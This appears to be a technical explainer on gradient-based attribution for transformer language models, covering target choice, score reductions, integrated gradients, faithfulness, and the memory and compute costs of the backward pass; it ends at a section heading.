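# Gradient-based attribution in transformers: what it costs, when its importance scores mislead, and how to fix them

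## What gradient attribution computes in a transformer

Gradient-based attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network's input, or each of the network's internal parts, mattered to one output. Suppose a language model reads "Can you stop the dog from" and predicts "barking". An attribution method gives each of the six words a score, and a large score should mean that the prediction depended on that word. The method calculates these scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which neural network training software already computes.

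The methods began with image classifiers. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of a photograph to map the regions that drove the label. Two refinements followed within four years. Gradient×input multiplies the derivative by the input value. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages derivatives along a path. They also tried IG on text, including a model that classified questions by the kind of answer wanted. They found from the scores that the name "charles" pushed this model towards "yes/no question", an accident of the training data. Language model researchers later applied the same formulas to words instead of pixels. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internal parts of these models also use gradient×input,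 under the name attribution patching.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, that the model learned in training. Each layer then updates the vector at each token position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

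A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position available to it (in a model that generates text left to right, the position itself and those before it). These dot products are the attention scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that are positive and add up to one. The block's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The MLP block, a small neural network, then processes each position separately.

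Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of contributions from the embedding and every earlier component. Layer normalization rescales this sum to a standard size. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that when one component's contribution grows, the rescaling shrinks all the others.

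To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state $y$ at the last position by a matrix $W$. The result, $z = Wy$, holds one logit (raw score) for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which completes the forward pass. The backward pass starts from one number at the output end and applies the chain rule through the same operations in reverse. It computes the derivative of that number with respect to every hidden state, head and neuron along the way, and finally with respect to every embedding. These calculations use intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing those results takes up memory.

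*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) writes the derivatives of $y$ with respect to one token's embedding as a square matrix. Computing the full matrix takes as many backward passes as the hidden state has dimensions. If we instead differentiate a single number computed from $y$, called the target, one backward pass covers all token positions.

### Choosing the target

Attribution scores depend on the choice of target. The obvious target is the logit of the predicted token. When Yin and Neubig (2022) used it in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* to explain GPT-2's prediction of "barking" in a sentence about a dog, the top score went to "from", the word just before the gap. This is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". They then used the difference between two logits as the target.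 With the same model and sentence, "dog" stood out for "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" stood out for "barking" instead of "walking".

Attributing a single logit can also mislead because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token that raises every logit by the same amount can therefore get a high score even though it has no effect on the prediction. Attributing the difference between two logits avoids this because the constant cancels.

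It cancels in a log-probability as well. Since $\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k .$$

This is a contrast between the chosen token and the probability-weighted average of the whole vocabulary, including the chosen token. If only two candidates $y$ and $w$ have non-negligible probability, the expression reduces to $(1-p_y)(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_w)$, which is the gradient of the logit difference times a factor that shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1. At $p_y = 0.99$, every score is a hundredth of what the logit difference would give. This factor doesn't change the ranking of tokens within the prompt, but it makes comparing the size of scores between confident and uncertain predictions misleading. Using the probability instead of the log-probability multiplies the gradient by $p_y$, which also leaves the ranking unchanged.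 Switching from the logit to the probability can reorder the tokens, though, and according to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), apparently nobody had measured how much this mattered in practice.

For an answer longer than one token, the usual target is the log-probability of the whole span, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the question and the answer so far. *ABLE* (2026) uses this target to score every word of a multiple-choice question against every answer option. One backward pass per option is enough, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. But contributions can cancel in that sum, so a question word with a positive score for the answer's first token and a negative score for its third can end up with a total near zero.

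Gradient attribution can also be used to explain the entire predicted distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution, the natural measure of how far it has moved, doesn't work as a target because it is at its minimum at the unchanged input, where its gradient is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues instead find the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most, and use the position of $y$ along that direction as the target. Another of their targets is the length of $y$, which governs how sharply the distribution peaks. They illustrate the first target with a Llama model translating Dante. For "mondo", the model put most of its probability on "world", so explaining a single logit would have been enough. For an idiomatic phrase, it spread its probability over several phrasings, so explaining a single logit would have meant picking one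 of them arbitrarily. In token-removal tests on six models and two datasets, these two targets did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

### From a gradient to one score per token

Write $f$ for the target, $x_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient of $f$ at that embedding. A pixel's brightness is one number, but an embedding has thousands of coordinates and so does $g_t$. To get a score for the token, someone has to reduce the vector to a number. The three standard methods are:

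$$\text{saliency:}\quad \lVert g_t \rVert$$

$$\text{gradient×input:}\quad g_t \cdot x_t$$

$$\text{integrated gradients:}\quad (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the integrated gradients formula, $x'$ is a baseline input that represents the absence of information. For text, it is often a sequence of all-zero embeddings. The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input.

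The reductions can give very different scores for the same token. For a small shift $\delta$ of the embedding, $f$ changes by about $g_t \cdot \delta$. The Euclidean (L2) norm of $g_t$ is the largest such change that a shift of unit length could cause, and it has no sign. The dot product $g_t \cdot x_t$ covers only the direction that shrinks the embedding to zero, and its sign shows whether the token raises or lowers the target. For example, take the embedding (3, 4) with gradient (4, −3). The gradient's L2 norm is 5 and its L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 7, but the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. Shrinking this embedding towards zero would have no effect to first order, but swapping the token for a different one might change $f$ a lot.

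Papers use the same names for different reductions, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* counts six versions of the plain gradient, from two targets and three reductions. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) multiplies gradient and embedding coordinate by coordinate and, in one version of "gradient×input", averages the absolute values. For the toy token, that average is 12, while the dot product is 0. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) treats the input as a one-hot vector (a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere) and multiplies the gradient by that vector. By the chain rule through the embedding table, this equals the dot product of gradient and embedding.

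### A worked example

Let the target be $f = 2a + ab$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so that $f = 5$. Here $a$ and $b$ represent two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings. The term $2a$ depends only on $a$, while $ab$ depends on both.

The function $f(a, b) = 2a + ab$ outputs 5 at $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Its derivatives there are $2 + b = 5$ for $a$ and $a = 1$ for $b$, so the gradient is (5, 1). Multiplying by the inputs gives gradient×input scores of (5, 3). These add up to 8, which is 3 more than the output, because both scores include the full product $ab = 3$.

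Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero follows the path $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the derivatives are $2 + 3\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Their averages along the path are 3.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances travelled, 1 and 3, gives attributions of (3.5, 1.5). The attributions now sum to 5, and each input gets half of the product.

Scores satisfy completeness when they add up to the change in output between baseline and input, $f(x) - f(x')$. To prove this for IG, let $h(\alpha)$ be the output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path from baseline to input. By the chain rule, its slope $h'(\alpha)$ is the sum over inputs of each derivative times that input's total change from the baseline. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives the change in output, $h(1) - h(0)$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores. Completeness also means the scores are in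 the same units as the output, so if the target is a logit, a score of 1.5 attributes 1.5 logits of the total change to that input.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. If the points are evenly spaced and end at the real input, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, the scores in the example add up to $5 + 3/m$, which is 8 with one step, 6.5 with two, 5.3 with ten and 5.06 with fifty. With one step, the method is the same as gradient×input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Sampling at the midpoint of each interval would give exactly 5 with a single step here, but only because the derivatives change linearly along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, though they used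 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the sum each time and adding steps if it is off.

Different paths can pass that check but divide the total differently. If the path raises $a$ to 1 first and then $b$ to 3, the scores are (2, 3). Raising $b$ first gives (5, 0). Both pairs add up to 5, as the scores from any path between the same endpoints must. The argument for the straight line is that, as Sundararajan and colleagues prove, it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. However, for the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3), IG from zero gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while averaging over the different orders of raising the inputs gives each input a half. They call a preference between these two results somewhat subjective.

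The scores also depend on the starting point, or baseline. With a baseline of $a = 1$, $b = 0$, the scores in the worked example become (0, 3), which add up to the new difference, 5 − 2. The right baseline for text is unclear because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes, left-to-right language models are not trained to treat a zero embedding as missing information.

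Transformers compute many products like $ab$. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by values, and many MLP blocks multiply two internal signals. Edin and colleagues give a case where double counting does more harm than in the example above. Suppose one input $X = 3$ feeds both a query, $4X = 12$, and a key, $5X = 15$. Their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all 180. The derivative is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, so gradient×input gives 3·120 = 360, twice the true effect. In $2a + ab$, each score was right for its own input and only the total was too high, but here the input's own score is wrong because it feeds both factors of the product.

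### Sensitivity, removal and shares

The methods answer different questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading the answer to one as the answer to another. The example separates them:

| What someone wants to know | Computation | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if this input moves slightly? | gradient | 5 | 1 | – |
| How much would the output drop without this input? | set it to zero and rerun | 5 | 3 | 8 |
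| (estimate of the same drop) | gradient×input | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| How much of the output belongs to this input? | IG from zero | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Local sensitivity is a rate, in units of output per unit of input, and doesn't measure how much of the input is present. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) demonstrates this with a regression model. For inputs that acted linearly on the output, the plain gradient was close to 1 in every instance, regardless of the input's value and therefore of how much it had added to that prediction. Estimating a change in output requires multiplying the rate by a distance, as gradient×input does. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this distinction to classify methods as "local" if they measure the effect of tiny changes and "global" if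 they measure an input's effect relative to a baseline.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each token by deleting or blanking one at a time and rerunning the model, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 extra forward passes. Gradient×input estimates all of those effects from one backward pass. The estimate is exact in the example because $f$ is linear in each input when the other stays fixed. It fails in the query-and-key case because the output grows with the square of $X$. In real networks, the output can also flatten out near the input, which makes the gradient close to zero and the estimate too small.

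The effects of removing inputs separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the example, removing $a$ lowers the output by 5, removing $b$ lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5. Saying that 30 percent of a score came from a particular document requires shares that add up to the total, which IG provides. It gives $b$ a share of 1.5 out of 5, even though removing $b$ lowers the output by 3.

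### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores can be wrong about the model and still look right to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard version of this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that does not describe what the model did.

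They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the model works. For this reason, they rule out using human ratings or human-made answer keys to test faithfulness.

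By that rule, part of the evidence for contrastive targets is evidence of plausibility. Yin and Neubig took sentences in which grammar determines the next word and checked whether the scores picked out the word responsible, such as "teenagers" for "themselves" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, scores from logit differences matched the grammar better overall than scores from single logits, which did not always beat random scores. This is a good reason to prefer contrastive targets when a person has to read the scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores show what the model used. A model can predict the right pronoun from some other cue, and a faithful method would then have to highlight that cue instead of the word that determines the pronoun grammatically.

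Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every heat-map of token scores assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. The function $2a + ab$ violates this assumption, because no pair of scores for $a$ and $b$ can show that the second term needs both inputs. They conclude that no method can be perfectly faithful, and that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Madsen and colleagues' results fit this conclusion. They considered a method faithful if masking the tokens it ranks highest and retraining the model lowers the model's performance more than masking random tokens does. Across eight datasets and two model architectures, no method was consistently best, and integrated gradients, which takes about fifty times as much computation as the plain gradient, was rarely worth the extra computation.

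## What the backward pass costs in memory and time

Gradient scores require a backward pass, which generating text does not. The backward pass takes extra time and memory, and memory is usually the tighter limit. An 8-billion-parameter (8B) model can answer a 4,096-token prompt on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Computing gradient scores for that answer can take more than 60 GB if the software stores every value the textbook calculation uses.

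### Why activations have to stay in memory

At each operation, the backward pass multiplies the gradient arriving from the output side by the operation's derivative, which often depends on the operation's inputs. In the earlier example $2a + ab$, the derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the program can't compute it if it has discarded $b$. The derivative of $2a$ is always 2, so that term requires no storage. The stored intermediate results are called activations, and the memory they take up is called activation memory.

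The operations in a transformer layer differ in the same way. In the table, $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the operation's output.

| Operation | Gradient it sends back | What has to stay in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weights, $y = Wx$ | $W^\top g$ to the input | only $W$, which is there anyway |
| (same operation) | $g\,x^\top$ to the weights | $x$ |
| Attention score, $s = q \cdot k$ | $g\,k$ to the query, $g\,q$ to the key | queries and keys |
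| Softmax, from scores to weights $p$ | $p_i\,(g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j)$ | attention weights |
| Sum of values, $\sum_i p_i v_i$ | $g \cdot v_i$ to each weight, $p_i\,g$ to each value | attention weights and values |
| Activation function in the MLP block | $g$ times the slope at the input | usually the input |
| Layer normalization | $g$, rescaled and recentred | the input |
| Adding a block's output to the hidden state | $g$, unchanged | nothing |

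Most of the memory goes to the MLP block and the attention weights. The MLP block widens each hidden state, often by a factor of three or four, before narrowing it again. Each attention head has a weight for every pair of tokens, so the number of weights grows with the square of the prompt length. One head's full grid of weights is called an attention map.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up the bytes for a GPT-style layer during training. With $s$ tokens, $b$ sequences at once, width $h$ and $a$ attention heads, the layer stores

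$$sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right)\ \text{bytes.}$$

The second term equals $5as^2b$, which is five bytes for every entry in the attention maps.

Attribution needs less memory than training. Training uses dropout, which zeroes random activations, but dropout is off when a finished model runs. According to Korthikanti and colleagues' itemized list, this removes $2sbh$ bytes of masks and three of the five bytes stored per attention weight. Attribution also doesn't need gradients for the weights, so the inputs to the linear layers don't have to be stored, which saves another $14sbh$ bytes. The total is then $sbh(18 + 2as/h)$ bytes. For 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and 4,096 tokens, the factor in parentheses falls from 194 to 82.

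The exact amount depends on details such as the activation function. Determined AI (2024) measured what the software library PyTorch stored for an MLP block of width 1,024 on two sequences of 4,096 tokens. With the smooth function GELU, it stored 150,994,944 bytes, matching Korthikanti and colleagues' count exactly. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it stored 83,886,080 bytes. PyTorch doesn't need to store ReLU's input because the slope is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere.

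### Input gradients and weight gradients

Unlike training, scoring input tokens doesn't require gradients for the weights, only for the embeddings and the hidden states that backpropagation passes through to reach them. People often compute the weight gradients anyway by mistake, because PyTorch treats a model's parameters as trainable by default, and a plain call to its backward function computes and stores a gradient for each one. For an 8B model in 16-bit precision, these unused gradients take up another 16 GB of memory. Attribution needs weight gradients only when it scores the weights themselves. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) reports that this took 584.9 seconds on a 3B model, compared with 12.1 seconds for a method without a backward pass.

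The weight gradients also account for about half of the backward pass's arithmetic. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, count the floating-point operations per layer as follows:

$$\text{forward: } sbh(24h + 4s) \qquad \text{input gradients: } sbh(24h + 8s) \qquad \text{weight gradients: } sbh(24h)$$

The terms with $24h$ come from multiplying by weight matrices. Computing $Wx$, $W^\top g$ and $g\,x^\top$ takes the same number of multiplications, so these terms are the same in all three. The terms with $s$ come from attention, which multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Both factors in these products are activations, so the backward pass needs a gradient for each, which takes twice as many multiplications as computing the products in the forward pass.

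When the prompt is as long as the model is wide ($s = h$), the compute for the forward pass, input gradients and weight gradients is in the ratio 28 to 32 to 24. Input gradients alone therefore take 1.14 times the compute of a forward pass, and input and weight gradients together take exactly twice as much. The usual rule that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, which *HelixPipe* (2025) also gives, includes the weight gradients. For short prompts, the compute for input gradients approaches that of one forward pass. For a prompt eight times as long as the model is wide, it rises to about 1.6 forward passes.

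Multiplying by the weights takes two operations per parameter for each token, according to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021). For an 8B model and 4,096 tokens, that is about 66 trillion operations, and attention adds about 9 trillion. The input gradients then take about 83 trillion and the weight gradients another 66 trillion.

Computing only input gradients saves less time in practice than the roughly one-third reduction predicted from the operation count. In *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, Bhatia and Dangel (2024) timed a forward and backward pass of LLaMa3-8B on eight sequences of 256 tokens. It took 1.39 seconds with all gradients and 1.13 seconds with input gradients only, a reduction of 19 percent. For Mistral-7B, the reduction was 26 percent.

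PyTorch's linear layers discard their inputs if the weights are frozen (marked as not trainable). But a neighbouring operation may keep the same tensor in memory, as a ReLU just before the layer does with its output, and then freezing the weights doesn't free that memory. The weights have to be frozen before the forward pass, because PyTorch selects what to store during that pass. Asking for only the embedding gradient afterwards saves computing the weight gradients, but PyTorch will already have stored the tensors needed for them.

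### A memory budget for an 8B model

The example here is a Llama-style model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and an MLP width of 14,336, running in 16-bit precision (2 bytes per number) on a 4,096-token prompt. One GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes, or about 1.07 GB.

- **Weights:** 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB, or about 15 GiB.
- **Layer inputs:** 4,096 tokens × 4,096 coordinates × 2 bytes = 32 MiB per layer, or 1 GiB for 32 layers.
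- **MLP intermediates:** a Llama-style MLP block produces four wide tensors, namely two projections of its input, one of these after the activation function, and the product that it then narrows. Each takes 4,096 × 14,336 × 2 bytes = 112 MiB, which makes 448 MiB per layer and 14 GiB in total.
- **Attention maps:** 32 heads × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 1 GiB per layer, or 32 GiB in total.

The activations take 47 GiB, three times as much as the weights. Together they take 62 GiB, which fits on an 80 GB GPU (about 75 GiB) unless unwanted weight gradients bring the total to 77 GiB.

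Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, reduced as above, gives 41 GiB for a model of this depth and width. Both counts include 32 GiB for the attention maps. They differ mostly in the MLP block, where a GPT-style model without weight gradients stores one wide tensor and the Llama-style budget has four. Freezing the weights also saves memory in the Llama-style block, though less. Only the gradient of the last weight matrix uses the product tensor, so the block's total falls from 14 GiB to 10.5. Storing the queries, keys, values and the inputs to each layer's second normalization adds 4 GiB. Software that calculates the softmax in 32-bit precision and then converts the result may keep both versions, which would triple the memory for attention maps to 96 GiB.

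Doubling the prompt length doubles the memory needed for layer inputs and MLP intermediates but quadruples the memory needed for attention maps. In this model, the attention maps take more memory than the MLP intermediates above 1,792 tokens.

| Activations stored (GiB) | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inputs | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| MLP intermediates | 3.5 | 14 | 112 |
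| Attention maps | 2 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Total | 5.75 | 47 | 2,168 |
| Total with fused attention | 4 | 16 | 128 |
| Total with fused attention and checkpointing | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 |

### Fused attention and checkpointing

The last two rows of the table rely on recomputation, which discards activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass reaches them.

Fused attention recalculates the attention maps during the backward pass instead of storing them. Standard software writes each map to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for the backward pass. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a version of fused attention that processes the map in tiles small enough to fit in the fast on-chip memory and never writes out the whole map. According to *DART* (2026), the forward pass stores only the attention output and, for each query $i$, the logarithm $L_i$ of the sum of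 its exponentiated scores. The backward pass recalculates each score $s_{ij}$ from the query and key, then recovers the attention weight exactly as $p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$.

In the 8B budget, the stored numbers $L_i$ take about 16 MiB in 32-bit precision and the attention outputs take 1 GiB. Together they replace 32 GiB of maps. The backward pass does more arithmetic, with five matrix multiplications per tile compared with two in the forward pass. It still runs two to four times faster than the standard version, according to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), because moving the maps in and out of main memory takes longer than recalculating them.

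Methods that read the attention maps can't use this saving, since the maps never exist as a whole.

Checkpointing applies recomputation to whole layers. The forward pass keeps only the layers' inputs, which together take 1 GiB in the example. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software reruns that layer from its input, uses the intermediates, then discards them. At any time, only one layer's intermediates are in memory, about half a GiB with fused attention.

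*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that recomputing activations requires a second forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues saw training slow down by 30 to 40 percent, and *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on training large video and robotics models, puts the extra arithmetic at about 33 percent. The relative increase is larger for attribution. A training step takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so one more adds a third. Attribution without weight gradients takes only about two, so the extra pass adds about half.

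A compromise is to recompute only the results that take much memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. In 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues chose to recompute the softmax and the operations around it. *Cosmos 3* ranks operations by how much arithmetic each stored byte saves, then stores the results of the highest-ranked ones until memory runs out. Attention outputs rank first by this measure. The two choices are compatible because the attention map is large and easy to recompute from the scores, while the output is small and takes a lot of arithmetic to recompute from scratch.

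### Testing the claim that backpropagation doubles memory

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) argue in *ATMAN* that gradient methods need too much memory for production use. According to their abstract, backpropagation takes almost twice the GPU memory of a forward pass. An operator would have to leave half of each GPU's memory free or run a separate copy of the model for explanations. Their alternative, AtMan, reduces the attention to one token at a time and measures how the prediction changes, so it needs only forward passes.

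The AtMan paper compares AtMan with a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021, which combines attention maps with gradients in every layer. The tests ran on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, using inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens processed one at a time. AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass. The Chefer method used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on larger models or longer inputs.

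In exchange, AtMan took longer, since explaining 1,024 tokens required 1,024 forward passes. In a test with 144 image tokens and prompts averaging 165 tokens, it took 1 to 3 seconds, about ten times as long as the Chefer method, even though it processed 16 variants at once. But with a 34B model, the Chefer method did not fit into a total of 80 GB of memory, even after memory improvements.

Several features of this comparison limit how far it generalizes. The Chefer method needs the attention maps and their gradients, so it stores two large grids per head, while gradient×input with fused attention stores none. Deiseroth and colleagues first ran the Chefer method with a full backward pass. This produces a gradient for every weight, which on its own would roughly double the memory at any input length. They later switched off gradients for everything except the attention tensors and reported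 that their conclusion held. They also say they used the other methods' published code without optimizing it.

Gradient×input, the least memory-intensive method they tried, added more than 50 percent to the memory of a forward pass and also failed at 34B. In the 8B budget, at 1,024 tokens with stored attention maps, activations take 5.75 GiB, or 39 percent of the memory used by the weights. Korthikanti and colleagues' unreduced formula gives 62 percent. An increase of 50 percent is therefore plausible for the longest inputs in the test, though the same calculation gives only about 5 percent for a 165-token prompt.

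"Almost twice" is therefore one point in a wide range, not a general rule. For the same 8B model, a backward pass without weight gradients can add memory equal to 5 percent of the weights, or more than 300 percent at 4,096 tokens with stored attention maps. Fused attention and checkpointing reduce that 300 percent to about 10 percent. The argument from production still has some force, because the weights of a 34B model in 16-bit precision take up 68 GB of an 80 GB GPU and leave little room for anything else.

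Deiseroth and colleagues avoid backpropagation, and so do Machiraju, Derry and colleagues (2024) in *Prospector Heads*. That paper also describes existing explanation methods as computationally inefficient, especially for large inputs such as gigapixel pathology slides. Its method trains a small add-on module to produce the scores instead.

### Gradients as the cheap option

Other researchers recommend gradient methods for their efficiency, which they mostly measure by the number of passes rather than memory use. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists one forward and one backward pass each for the plain gradient, gradient×input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP replaces ordinary derivatives with special rules for sharing out the output score. The abstract of *AttnLRP*, which extends LRP to attention, likewise compares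 the computation it needs to that of a single backward pass.

Two programs can run the same number of passes but take different amounts of time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* computed AttnLRP scores with two programs, one that overrides the backward calculation at every layer and one that uses PyTorch's ordinary gradients. The second was 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on the model and GPU.

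According to the documentation of LXT, a software library for AttnLRP, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. That is the classic result for checkpointing once every few layers. In the 8B model with fused attention, storing only every sixth layer's input would keep six layers' intermediates in memory at once, about 3 GiB at 4,096 tokens. Storing every layer's input takes half as much memory, because a layer's input is much smaller than the intermediates the layer computes from it.

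Timings published in January 2026 show how much the number of passes matters. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used a single 48 GB GPU to measure how long each method took to explain two models' classifications of IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

| Seconds per review | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
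| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gradient×input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Reading attention weights takes only a forward pass, so 0.31 seconds is roughly the time for one. On Llama-8B, gradient×input took twice as long, which is consistent with the operation count for one forward pass plus input gradients. ReAGent, which replaces words with alternatives from a second language model, took about as long as 56 forward passes, even after Huang and Chan reduced its settings to make it practical to run. Value Zeroing, which sets tokens' value vectors to zero inside the model, took about as long as 146.

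Gradient×input was 28 times as fast as ReAGent and 72 times as fast as Value Zeroing. Integrated gradients (IG) had a much smaller lead, which depends on the number of steps.

### Integration steps and long answers

At 0.63 seconds for each forward and backward pass, 16 steps of IG would take about 10 seconds. Huang and Chan measured 6.45 seconds, probably because they ran eight steps at a time, which uses the GPU more fully. At the measured rate, 50 steps would take about 20 seconds, longer than ReAGent. 300 steps, the upper end of what Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, would take two minutes, longer than Value Zeroing.

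Running several steps in one batch also multiplies activation memory. A batch of eight steps on a 4,096-token prompt would need 128 GiB in the 8B budget, even with fused attention. Deiseroth and colleagues' implementation of IG mostly ran out of memory, and Huang and Chan chose their batch size to balance stability and memory.

Attribution also takes longer for longer answers if each answer token needs its own set of scores. If each token takes as long as the one-word answer in the IMDb task, a 200-token answer takes about two minutes with gradient×input, 21 minutes with 16-step IG and two and a half hours with Value Zeroing. Gradient methods can save some of this time by running the forward pass once over the prompt and answer together, keeping the activations, and running a backward pass from each answer token in turn. For $T$ answer tokens, this takes one forward and $T$ backward passes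 instead of $T$ of each. IG needs one forward and $T$ backward passes at every step.

If one set of scores for the whole answer is enough, a single backward pass can replace all $T$. Take the span target introduced earlier, $F = \sum_t f_t$, where $f_t$ is the log-probability of the answer's $t$-th token. For an input token with embedding $x_i$, gradient×input gives

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F \;=\; x_i \cdot \sum_t \nabla_{x_i} f_t \;=\; \sum_t \left( x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f_t \right).$$

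The first equality is the sum rule for derivatives, and the second holds because a dot product distributes over a sum. The left side takes one backward pass, and the right side is the sum of the scores computed separately for each answer token. The same argument covers weighted sums with fixed weights, and also IG, because averaging along a path is linear. IG with $m$ steps therefore takes $m$ backward passes regardless of the answer's length.

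The argument fails if a nonlinear function is applied to each answer token's scores before they are added. Suppose an input embedding is (2, 1) and the gradients of two answer tokens at that embedding are (3, 4) and (−3, 4). The separate gradient×input scores are 10 and −2, which add to 8. The summed gradient is (0, 8), and its dot product with the embedding is also 8. But each gradient has a norm of 5, so adding the norms gives 10, while the norm of the summed gradient is 8. Adding the absolute values of the separate scores gives 12, and setting negative scores to zero before adding gives 10. These nonlinear totals can't be recovered from the summed gradient. Computing them, or finding which answer token each input token affected, requires $T$ backward passes.

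### Savings that leave the scores unchanged

Some ways of saving memory change the model being explained. Huang and Chan, for example, compressed the weights of a 70B model to 4 bits each to fit it on one 80 GB GPU. The scores then describe the compressed model, which is a problem if people use the original. The measures below change only rounding errors, and those with no drawback come first.

1. **Freeze the weights before the forward pass** and request gradients only for the embeddings. In the 8B example, this avoids 16 GB of weight gradients, several GiB of activations and almost 30 percent of the arithmetic.
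2. **Sum the log-probabilities of a span** and run one backward pass, as long as the scores are signed and only their total matters. For a 200-token answer, this replaces 200 backward passes.
3. **Use fused attention**, unless the method reads the attention maps. At 4,096 tokens, it reduces 32 GiB to about 1 GiB and saves time as well.
4. **Calculate logits only where the target needs them.** With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logits for all 4,096 positions take about 1 GiB per copy, but explaining the next token requires only the last position.
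5. **Run the start of the prompt without gradients** if it needs no scores. In a left-to-right model, a token affects only its own position and later ones. If a 3,000-token instruction precedes a 1,000-token document and only the document matters, the software can treat the instruction's keys and values as constants and store activations for 1,000 tokens.
6. **Process fewer integration steps or prompts at a time.** Activation memory falls in proportion, and the average over the steps stays the same, but the GPU may work less efficiently.
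7. **Checkpoint the layers** if the activations still don't fit. With fused attention, this reduces 16 GiB to about 1.5 GiB at 4,096 tokens and adds roughly half to the computing time.

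## Why a gradient can misjudge importance

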